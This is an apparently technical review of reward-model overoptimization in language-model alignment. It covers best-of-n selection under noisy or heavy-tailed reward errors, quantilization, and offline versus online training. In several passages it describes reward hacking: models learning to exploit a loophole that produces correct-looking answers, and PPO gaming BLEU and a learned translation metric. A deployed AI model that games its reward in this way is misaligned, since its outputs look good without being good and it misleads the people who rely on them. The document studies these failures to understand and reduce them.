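$$\mathbb{E}[\,X \mid X + Z = s\,] = s\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

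If the true reward and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, half of the gain in proxy reward is also a gain in true reward. Best-of-100 raises the proxy reward by 3.55 on average and the true reward by 1.77, while best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29. If the error instead has four times the variance of the true reward, the true reward rises by only a fifth as much as the proxy, so best-of-100 adds 5.61 to the proxy reward and 1.12 to the true reward.

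The fraction in the formula is always positive, so stricter selection under such noise never lowers the average true reward. Gui and colleagues extend this result to any independent error whose density has a concave logarithm. This class includes the Gaussian and several distributions with somewhat fatter tails.

The gold scores in the 2022 experiment did fall, so noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to proxies failing outside their training data. For example, if a proxy rewards length, selection can favor answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

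### Heavy tails and uneven errors

Independent noise can also cause a decline if very large errors are common enough. Suppose half of a model's responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error. The table gives the chance that a response with a given proxy score is good, for three error distributions with scale 1.

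| Error distribution | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 | Limit at very high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's $t$, 3 degrees of freedom (power-law tails) | 75% | 68% | 55% | 50% |

A good response needs an error of 19 to score 20, and a bad response needs an error of 20. Under a Gaussian, the larger error is about 300 million times less likely, so a response that scores 20 is almost certainly good. Under the $t$ distribution, it is only about 1.2 times less likely, so the score is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove the general version for bounded true rewards. As $n$ grows, the true reward of best-of-$n$ approaches the highest possible value with Gaussian errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually falls back to the average of unselected responses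 with power-law errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had derived the same rise and fall for a bounded goal and power-law errors. Their rough rule for safe selection is that if the measure and the goal have correlation $\rho$, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ can be counterproductive. This limit is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent at 0.99. Keeping only the top 10 percent would require a correlation of about 0.995. No reward model trained on human preferences has a correlation near that level, so ordinary filters would be too strict if errors had power-law tails.

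The available measurements suggest that reward models usually don't have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for text with extreme scores and found that the tails of the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors. They still treat heavy tails as a risk for future sources of reward, because heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere. If the errors were heavy-tailed, some policies could reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no gain in true reward, even under a KL penalty. Best-of-$n$ has a milder failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the proxy reward under best-of-$n$ grows no faster than a power of $\log n$ if the tails of the reward distribution shrink at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$, a condition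 that covers a broad class of distributions. For these distributions, the proxy reward therefore can't grow uncontrollably at any practical $n$, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

A more ordinary danger is a reward model that is less consistent on bad responses than on good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study tasks where each answer is either correct or incorrect. They treat best-of-$n$ as a contest between the highest score among the correct answers and the highest among the incorrect ones. Let the scores of the two groups be Gaussian with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ scores grows roughly like $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. With few samples the group with the higher mean tends to win, and with many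 samples the group with the larger spread does. If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger spread, the lead changes hands at around

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose that correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples, and if they have one of 1.5, it comes at about 7. As the number of samples grows past the crossover, accuracy falls toward zero, even though the reward model rates correct answers higher on average. The formula gives only a leading-order estimate, but it shows how much a modest difference in spread can matter.

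Gui and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with a continuous true reward. When the Gaussian error was largest for the worst responses, best-of-$n$ could do worse than choosing at random. In one setting where this happened, the reward model still had a ranking accuracy of 0.828. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has thicker tails where the goal is worse. Increasingly strict selection on the measure then drives the goal toward minus infinity.

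In tests of real reward models, Gui and colleagues found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. The tests used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five kinds of task, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. The researchers also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and scored them with four reward models. They found no statistically supported decline in accuracy when the reward models received both question and answer.

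The clear failure came when they removed the question from the input. With one reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 then peaked at $n = 4$ and fell by 6 percentage points by $n = 256$. The decline was no longer significant when they kept the question's place in the input but masked its text, so the unfamiliar format probably caused the drop. However, these tasks have checkable answers, so a preference for long or flattering prose would not show up in accuracy unless it affected whether the selected answers were correct.

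### When rare errors are enough

The offline argument assumes that badly overrated responses are rare, which helps only if selection is too weak to be likely to find them. Suppose that 99 percent of a model's responses have a true reward of just under 0.5 and are scored correctly, while the other 1 percent have a true reward of 0 but score 0.5. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.05. But best-of-100 returns a worthless response whenever it draws at least one, which happens 63 percent of the time, and the average true reward falls from about 0.5 to 0.18.

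Huang and colleagues turned this into a general result in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They compare best-of-$n$ with any target policy $\pi^*$ that one might hope to match. Write $\varepsilon$ for the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting model's responses, and $C$ for the target's coverage, the average under $\pi^*$ of its density ratio to the starting model. Up to constants and logarithms, the true reward of best-of-$n$ falls short of the target's by at most

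$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The term $C/n$ shrinks because more samples make it likelier that a response as good as the target's is among them. The other term grows because more samples also turn up more responses with large errors. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, since for any $n$ there are problems, much like the example above, on which best-of-$n$ loses about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

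Choosing the best $n$ balances the two terms, but the guaranteed bound on the loss still shrinks only like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while a better algorithm can reach $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.01, these bounds are about 0.046 and 0.01, leaving out constants. The rate is slower because $n$ must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid bad ones.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the jobs. It draws many responses and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights

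$$w(x,y) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, and the cutoff $\lambda(x)$ makes the weights average 1. Responses that score below the cutoff get zero weight, and above it the weight increases linearly with the proxy reward. These weights exactly maximize proxy reward with a penalty on $\chi^2$ divergence. No weight can exceed roughly the range of the reward divided by $\beta$, however many responses the algorithm draws, so extra samples can't push performance below the guaranteed level. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the loss is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, the best that any algorithm can guarantee.

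These weights have the same shape as the advantage weights used in offline training. Exponential weights don't share the guarantee, and Huang and colleagues point out that they can fail to meet it whatever the temperature.

In these experiments, the quality of the reward model mattered more than the selection rule. The table shows results on GSM8K, with Phi-3-Mini as the language model and 8,192 samples per question. Each figure is the percentage gain in accuracy over the same model without selection, and the pessimistic method used its best value of $\beta$.

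| Reward model | Best-of-$n$ | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Selection with the weakest reward model made the answers worse than no selection. With the two strongest, selecting from even 8,192 samples did no visible harm, and pessimism did not help. Across all tasks, many of the differences between best-of-$n$ and the pessimistic method were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers were simply right or wrong. Their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-$n$ is nearly optimal in that case.

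### A filter as the remedy

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to how the 2025 analysis measures success. Reward models are trained on comparisons, so the scale of their scores is partly arbitrary. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response best-of-$n$ selects. They therefore measure the reward model by its pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is how often it misranks two responses from the starting model, and the result by its win rate, which is the chance that the selected response is truly better than a fresh response from the starting model.

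By these measures, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The difficult cases for average reward involve rare responses with very large rewards, and missing them lowers the win rate only slightly. Too large an $n$ still hurts performance because the reward-model error term in the bound grows roughly in proportion to $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw many responses, keep the top fraction $1/M$ by proxy reward, and return one of them at random. This is called quantilization, and it produces the same distribution that training on filtered responses aims for. The error term becomes $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ and no longer depends on the number of samples. They also prove that the $\chi^2$ method can do much worse than this filter when win rate is the goal.

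Their argument gives a concrete floor for the filter. By the reward model's own judgment, a response from the top $1/M$ beats a fresh one with probability $1 - 1/(2M)$. The density ratio is at most $M$, so the true win rate is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{2M} - M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$$

If the reward model misjudges 1 percent of pairs, a top-10-percent filter has a true win rate of at least 85 percent. But RAFT's reward model disagreed with people on about a quarter of pairs. At that error rate, the guaranteed win rate is below 50 percent for every $M$, so the theorem doesn't rule out that filtering makes responses worse. Some of that disagreement was noise in the human labels, and real errors are seldom arranged in the worst possible way. Filters can still work well with such reward models, but since the theorem doesn't guarantee it, the reason must be that the models' errors are benign.

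### Reweighting a fixed pool

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyze soft best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ responses and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward divided by a temperature. A very high temperature makes the choice random, and a very low one gives ordinary best-of-$n$. They find in theory and in experiments that soft best-of-$n$ suffers less from overoptimization, especially with a poor reward model. The measure of error in their analysis is close to the average squared error at high temperatures and approaches the square of the largest error as the temperature falls.

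The closest current test of reward weighting on a fixed set of responses comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how much true reward one can gain when $M$ comparisons went into the reward model (here $M$ counts comparisons, not the strictness of a filter) and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting model. Their answer is that the attainable gain grows like

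$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

In their theoretical model, the responses have independent Gaussian true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such rewards is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, and best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence $K$ close to $\log n$, so the gain in reward grows as the square root of $K$. The comparison data impose a separate limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data cannot distinguish among the others. Even perfect use of the data can do no better than picking the best of those $2M$, so the achievable gain grows only as the square root of $\log M$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no further gain and may start to exploit errors.

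The limit rises very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the gain by only 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with much larger models than those of 2022. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt from a single unchanged language model. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any optimization strength. With the smallest proxy and best-of-$n$, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for a curve in $\log M$, 80.3 percent for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 percent for a straight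 line in $M$. The first two results are too close to settle the exact form for that proxy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$ for the two larger proxies.

They then replaced best-of-$n$ with what they call policy tilting, an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did not train a policy. For each prompt, they took the same 8,192 responses, weighted each in proportion to the exponential of its scaled proxy reward, and computed the weighted average of the gold reward. These weights define the distribution that exponentially weighted likelihood would learn from this pool if the model could fit it perfectly.

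The peaks followed the same law, with $\sqrt{\log M}$ explaining 99.1 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy. The result also held when noise changed a third of the preference labels, although the fit was somewhat looser, at 95.1 percent for best-of-$n$ and 94.7 percent for reweighting. In these tests, the reward model's training data placed the same limit on spreading weight over a fixed pool as on picking a single winner.

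The experiment tests reward weighting under easier conditions than it would face in practice. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best optimization strength for each proxy, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do. Their law describes the height of the peak but not how steeply true reward falls beyond it. The experiment also reweights the 8,192 existing responses, whereas a trained network would generate new ones. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

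## Does the trained model stay within the dataset?

The trained model does not literally stay within the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains one 100-token response to a prompt, and the trained model gives each of its tokens a probability of 60 percent. The model will write that exact response less than once in $10^{22}$ attempts, so nearly everything it writes for this prompt is text that the reward model never scored. Some departure from the data is necessary, because a model that could only repeat its data would be useless on new prompts. But the ceiling on harm is a property of the exact optimum, and it limits harm from a real model only to the extent that new responses resemble the weighted data.

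Weighted likelihood training can teach a model to reproduce features of highly weighted responses on prompts where they don't belong. Contrastive preference methods can do the same, and they can also reach a low loss while moving probability away from every response in the data. Most of the evidence of overoptimization in offline training comes from contrastive methods.

### How a feature spreads to unscored responses

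If a model stored a separate probability for every response, training could raise one and leave the rest almost untouched. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. After a gradient step of size $\eta$ on a response $y$ with weight $w$, the probability of a different response $y'$ to a different prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, w\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

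The response $y'$ gains probability, regardless of its own score, if the two gradients point in similar directions. They often do when two responses share wording, tone or format.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported this side effect in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They fine-tuned models on only the preferred response of each pair, which amounts to weights of 1 and 0, and tracked the probabilities of both responses in held-out pairs. The preferred responses became more likely, but so did the rejected ones, and the gap between them ended up near zero. This happened with both a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Mistral 7B. The models seem to have learned mainly what the two responses had in common.

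A toy model shows how length can spread. Suppose training can adjust only one number, $\theta$, which multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\theta \cdot \text{length}}$ before normalization. On the training prompts, the starting model's answer lengths are Gaussian, with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 20. Each training pair has a 90-token and a 110-token answer. The reward model always scores the longer one higher, and a filter keeps only that one. Weighted-likelihood training then raises $\theta$ until the model's answers average 110 tokens, the same as the kept answers, which happens at $\theta = 0.025$.

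On the training prompts, average length cannot exceed the average of the kept data, but nothing enforces this limit on a new prompt. If the starting model's answers to the new prompt also average 100 tokens but have a standard deviation of 60, the same $\theta$ adds 90 tokens to the average. A 220-token answer becomes 6.5 times as likely, although the filter could at most double the probability of any answer to a training prompt. A real network can learn to lengthen some kinds of answers and not others, but it has to learn which ones from the same data.

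### Overoptimization in contrastive training

Rafailov and colleagues studied three contrastive methods. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss in each depends on a single quantity:

$$z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(z)$, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) minimizes $(z-1)^2$, and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) minimizes $\max(0, 1-z)$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model in KL divergence.

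The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of $\beta$, and 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. Under all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Most runs with a wide KL budget performed best after about 25 percent of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. No model had trained on any pair twice by then, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

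The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimization. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also described these win rates well. Rafailov and colleagues found similar patterns with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on conversations with an assistant.

Rafailov and colleagues used response length to predict how much more likely each response had become during training. Length explained a much larger share of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and the relationship was stronger when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. Penalizing length did not remove the overoptimization, so length was not the only feature involved.

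In the toy length model, contrastive losses increase the average answer length much more than weighted likelihood does. The two answers in each pair differ by 20 tokens, so $z = 20\beta\theta$. DPO's loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, so it has no minimum and the answers get longer without limit. IPO's loss reaches its minimum at $z = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that means $\theta = 0.5$ and an average length of 300 tokens, compared with 110 for weighted likelihood on the same pairs.

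### The three-response example

Rafailov and colleagues also give an example in which a contrastive loss is as low as possible while the model gives its data no probability at all. A prompt has three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The dataset contains two contradictory comparisons, one in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and one in which $y_2$ beats $y_1$. The third response never appears. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the total DPO loss is

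$$-\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z), \qquad z = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}$$

This loss is smallest when $z = 0$, so any model that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same probability minimizes it. Weighted likelihood instead gives each response a weight of 1, because each wins once, so its loss is $-\log\pi_\theta(y_1) - \log\pi_\theta(y_2)$.

| Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | DPO loss | Weighted-likelihood loss |
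|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 1.39 | 5.99 |
| Approaching 0, 0, 1 | 1.39 | Grows without limit |

The contradiction gives the DPO loss a minimum at a finite $z$, but it doesn't determine how much total probability the two responses receive. For any pair, contradictory or not, the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so halving both leaves the loss unchanged. The freed probability goes to other responses, and how the network generalizes determines which ones.

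Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step. They fine-tuned it on three example paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. With all three losses, the network ended up giving substantial probability to some paths outside the data, although the results varied considerably between runs.

Language models can likewise become less likely to produce the responses in their training data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that offline IPO made even the winning responses in its training data less likely. Tajwar and colleagues saw the same when they trained the Pythia model with DPO. With Mistral 7B, however, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The response pairs used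 to train Mistral often came from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Tajwar and colleagues think the clearer contrast helped.

A drop in the probability of preferred responses isn't always harmful. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as these responses became less likely. A model may have to move somewhat beyond its data to improve, but the contrastive loss does little to stop it from going too far.

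*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) explains why the restraint weakens. Near the reference model, the contrastive loss contains a term proportional to $z^2$. The gradient of this term matches that of a KL penalty if the responses come from the current model. With a fixed dataset, the two gradients diverge as the model moves away from the reference. The term then lowers the probability of both winning and losing responses, and responses outside the dataset become more likely.

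### Why weighted likelihood has no such minimum

Suppose a model shifts a fraction $\delta$ of its probability to responses outside the data by multiplying the probability of every response in the data by $1-\delta$. If the weights for that prompt add up to $W$, the weighted-likelihood loss changes by exactly

$$-W\log(1-\delta)$$

This is positive for any $\delta$ above zero and grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1, so moving all probability off the data gives the worst possible loss. The result requires non-negative weights. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that with negative weights, the loss can fall without limit as a poorly scored response becomes less likely.

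The loss also limits how much probability the model can put on responses outside the data. If its loss on a prompt, divided by $W$, is within $\kappa$ of the lowest possible value, that probability is at most $1 - e^{-\kappa}$, which is 9.5 percent for $\kappa = 0.1$. But for the 100-token response at the start of this section, $\kappa$ is about 51, so the limit is almost 100 percent. For real language models, the result is useful because it shows that weighted likelihood always pushes the model toward the data, however far away it is. The responses it writes that aren't in the data come from imperfect fitting and generalization.

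This restraint can make the model less accurate. When Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics using only its correct answers, training was stable, but the model was substantially less accurate than one that also learned from the incorrect answers.

### Tests where leaving the data would pay

If weighted likelihood keeps a model closer to its data, it should do worse when the best behavior lies outside that data. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated control tasks, such as walking and moving objects, by comparing two methods that used the same learned value functions. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates recorded actions with exponential weights. DDPG+BC follows the slope of the value function toward actions with higher predicted value, while an imitation term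 holds it near the data.

DDPG+BC matched or outperformed AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value function. The largest differences came on datasets of varied, mostly poor exploratory behavior. On one walking task, DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR 99. Park and colleagues point out that AWR's actions are always mixtures of the recorded actions, so they stay within the convex hull of the data, whereas DDPG+BC can move outside it to actions with higher estimated value. On the walking task, AWR's actions clustered near the center of the range, while DDPG+BC's spread further out.

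A mixture of recorded actions can still be a new and bad action. If half of the recorded drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, averaging their steering sends the car into the obstacle. Language models choose between separate tokens and don't average them, so the result about the convex hull doesn't directly apply to them.

Park and colleagues measured true performance on the task, and choosing actions outside the dataset usually improved it. The value functions must therefore have been accurate enough to guide the policy somewhat beyond the recorded actions. If they had badly overrated unusual actions, DDPG+BC's greater freedom to choose them could have lowered its performance. The experiment supports the claim that weighted-likelihood training keeps a policy closer to its data, but it doesn't show that this prevents exploitation.

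Strong weighting in AWR leaves few effective examples, because an action with weight $e^{10}$ counts as much as nearly 3,000 actions with weight $e^2$. This led to severe overfitting on a small maze dataset. The weights can also become irrelevant if every recorded situation is unique, because a flexible enough network can give each recorded action a high probability regardless of its weight, which amounts to ordinary imitation.

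A language dataset with one response per prompt has the same property. On each training prompt, the exact optimum is to repeat the recorded response, as long as its weight is above zero. The weights change the model's behavior only because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt and can't fit every response perfectly. For such datasets, reward weighting works entirely through generalization, which therefore can't be treated as a minor departure from the theory.

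Park and colleagues also found that performance depended heavily on situations outside the data. When they continued training with new interaction on six tasks, the policy often became more accurate in the situations it encountered on its own, but not in those from the original dataset. Language models have a similar problem because each token follows text from the dataset in training but follows the model's own text in use. An early departure from the data can therefore lead to contexts unlike any in it.

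Tajwar and colleagues test this more directly on language models, using artificial rewards based on length. In one task, shorter answers always received more reward, and the starting model rarely produced the shortest ones. DPO shortened answers much more than offline reward-weighted regression or fine-tuning on the preferred answers did. In a second task, answers of about average length received the most reward, and all three methods performed similarly. DPO did better in the first task because it moved further in the rewarded direction, so if a reward model had favored short answers by mistake, reward-weighted regression would have done less damage.

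Tang and colleagues found that the result of likelihood training depends closely on its data. They saved all the responses generated during online training, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them offline. When the loss only raised the probability of the better response in each pair, the offline model performed about as well as the online one at the same KL divergence. With IPO, the offline model usually performed much worse than the online one, even though its dataset covered the same responses. Likelihood training on such data can therefore recover much of the benefit of online training, but it could also copy any exploits the online model found.

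### How far filtered fine-tuning moves a language model

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured how filtered training affects performance on tasks outside the dataset. They had Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answer the training questions, then fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers. The target tasks were following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another.

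For similar gains on the target task, filtered fine-tuning caused a much larger drop in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. Lowering the learning rate tenfold made this drop smaller, but the models then gained less on the target task, even with more passes through the data.

Of all models that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, which is exactly the distribution that filtering aims for. If the starting model is right half the time, the divergence on the target task is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The additional damage therefore probably comes from the way training approximates this distribution rather than from the distribution itself.

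A finite sample is one likely cause. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) warns that a model fine-tuned on filtered samples can overfit to the fixed pool of responses. Chen and colleagues found that generating new responses at the start of each pass substantially reduced the damage, which fits this explanation. If a learned reward model replaced the correctness check, however, new responses would restore the feedback loop that a fixed dataset avoids.

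*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a similar result from comparing online reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the responses come from other sources. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, predicted how much performance the model lost on old tasks. A quadratic curve explained 96 percent of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71 percent in language models. Online training reached high accuracy with a smaller divergence than supervised training. In the image experiment, however, supervised training preserved more old-task performance than online training when it used the correct labels that required the smallest divergence, so the responses a model learned from mattered more than the algorithm.

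Shenfeld and colleagues also tested online training that learned only from correct responses. It moved the model less than offline training did and achieved higher accuracy on the new task. According to Lambert's summary, the source of the data accounted for the difference, and making incorrect responses less likely had no discernible effect. Non-negative weights alone therefore don't keep a model near its starting point. The ceiling on density ratios doesn't either, because it limits how far the model can move from the distribution that produced the data. If people or a much larger model wrote the responses, even perfect training can take the model far from its starting point.

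In both comparisons of fine-tuning with online training, the reward for language models depended on whether an answer was correct or the task had succeeded. The results therefore measure side effects on other tasks and provide little evidence about how often a model exploits a faulty reward model.

Errors in the filter can also spread through generalization. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) studies prompts with a loophole that lets a model produce the correct final answer without solving the problem. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps these responses, and fine-tuning on them can teach the model to look for the loophole. Removing suspected cases before fine-tuning reduced reward hacking and improved performance on the real task. The model had written all of these responses itself, so staying within the dataset would not have prevented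 the problem.

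## What did direct comparisons with online reinforcement learning find?

Three papers from 2023 compared a reward-weighted method with PPO, and all three reported that the reward-weighted method did better. Online training did better in later experiments, which matched the data and the loss more closely. Most of these comparisons don't isolate exploitation, because a model can produce poor responses either by exploiting the reward model or by learning too little from it.

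### What a comparison should hold equal

To find out which method exploits a reward model less, one has to compare them at the same level of something. The candidates are the proxy reward reached, the KL divergence from the starting model, and the compute spent. The choice can reverse the verdict, as these invented measurements show:

| Checkpoint | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | KL divergence | GPU-hours |
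|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, final | 1.0 | 0.7 | 20 | 10 |
| Online, early | 1.0 | 0.6 | 8 | 20 |
| Online, middle | 2.0 | 1.1 | 20 | 40 |
| Online, final | 4.0 | 0.2 | 60 | 120 |

Which method has the higher true reward depends on how they are compared. Offline training does better when both methods reach a proxy gain of 1.0, when both get 20 GPU-hours, or when both run to the end. Online training does better at a KL divergence of 20, or if developers can find each method's best checkpoint.

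Comparing the true reward of offline and online methods at equal proxy reward comes closest to testing whether offline training limits exploitation. Without this control, a method can look safe just because it barely raises the proxy reward. The proxy reward should be the training reward model's score on fresh responses to new prompts. The true reward should come from people or from a scorer that doesn't share that model's errors.

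Comparing methods at equal KL divergence shows how much each gains from a given amount of movement away from the initial model, but KL divergence is a poor measure of optimization, as Gao and colleagues warned. Comparing them at equal compute is useful to a developer with a budget. Such comparisons tend to favor offline training, which can reuse every scored response, but they reveal little about reward-model errors.

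### When PPO hardly raises the proxy reward

Gulcehre and colleagues compared ReST with PPO on IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English translation benchmark, using a small model with six encoder and six decoder layers. The reward model, Metric X, scored each translation without using a human reference. On a scale from 0 to 100, the supervised starting model averaged 70.9, PPO reached 71.6, and ReST reached 77.8 after one sampling round and four filtering steps. PPO scored lower than ReST despite using more distinct samples (24 million versus 16 million). Training on ReST's generated translations without filtering gave 71.9, slightly more than PPO achieved using the reward model.

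PPO's BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues see the fall as a sign of potential reward hacking. PPO's proxy reward rose by 0.7 points, so if BLEU tracks quality here, the reward model must have increasingly overrated PPO's translations. But that gain is small next to ReST's 6.9 points, and training that simply damaged the model could produce similar results. BLEU can also penalize a correct translation for using different words from the reference.

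ReST's result is also ambiguous. Its proxy reward rose by 6.9 points without any change in BLEU, so either the translations improved in ways that BLEU misses or part of the gain was exploitation. Metric X was known to sometimes give a higher score when a sentence was repeated. Its scores also varied most among translations that people rated poorly, and this kind of error can make stricter selection counterproductive. The researchers chose ReST's checkpoints using the same reward-model score they then used to compare it with PPO. Human raters preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's, but they did not evaluate PPO's.

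In a footnote, Gulcehre and colleagues add that PPO can quickly learn to exploit BLEU and the learned translation metric BLEURT, producing translations that score well but read worse. This supports the case for offline training more directly than the main comparison does, but they give no figures for it.

Baheti and colleagues ran a larger comparison on conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant. All methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training rewards, and a 6.5-billion-parameter one scored the responses to about 8,200 test conversations. Each result is an average over three runs.

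| Method | Average test reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Likelihood weighted by reward | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| Likelihood weighted by advantage | 56.4 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL with a per-token probability ratio | 57.6 | 40.1 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |

The two rows for plain weighted likelihood are the most relevant to the offline argument, and both have much higher scores than PPO. Almost all of the difference is in helpfulness. On the prompts that tried to elicit harmful responses, PPO averaged 64.0 and the per-token version of A-LoL averaged 64.4, but on the three sets of requests for help, PPO was 11 to 16 points behind. Many of PPO's answers were short and safe, such as an apology for not understanding the question.

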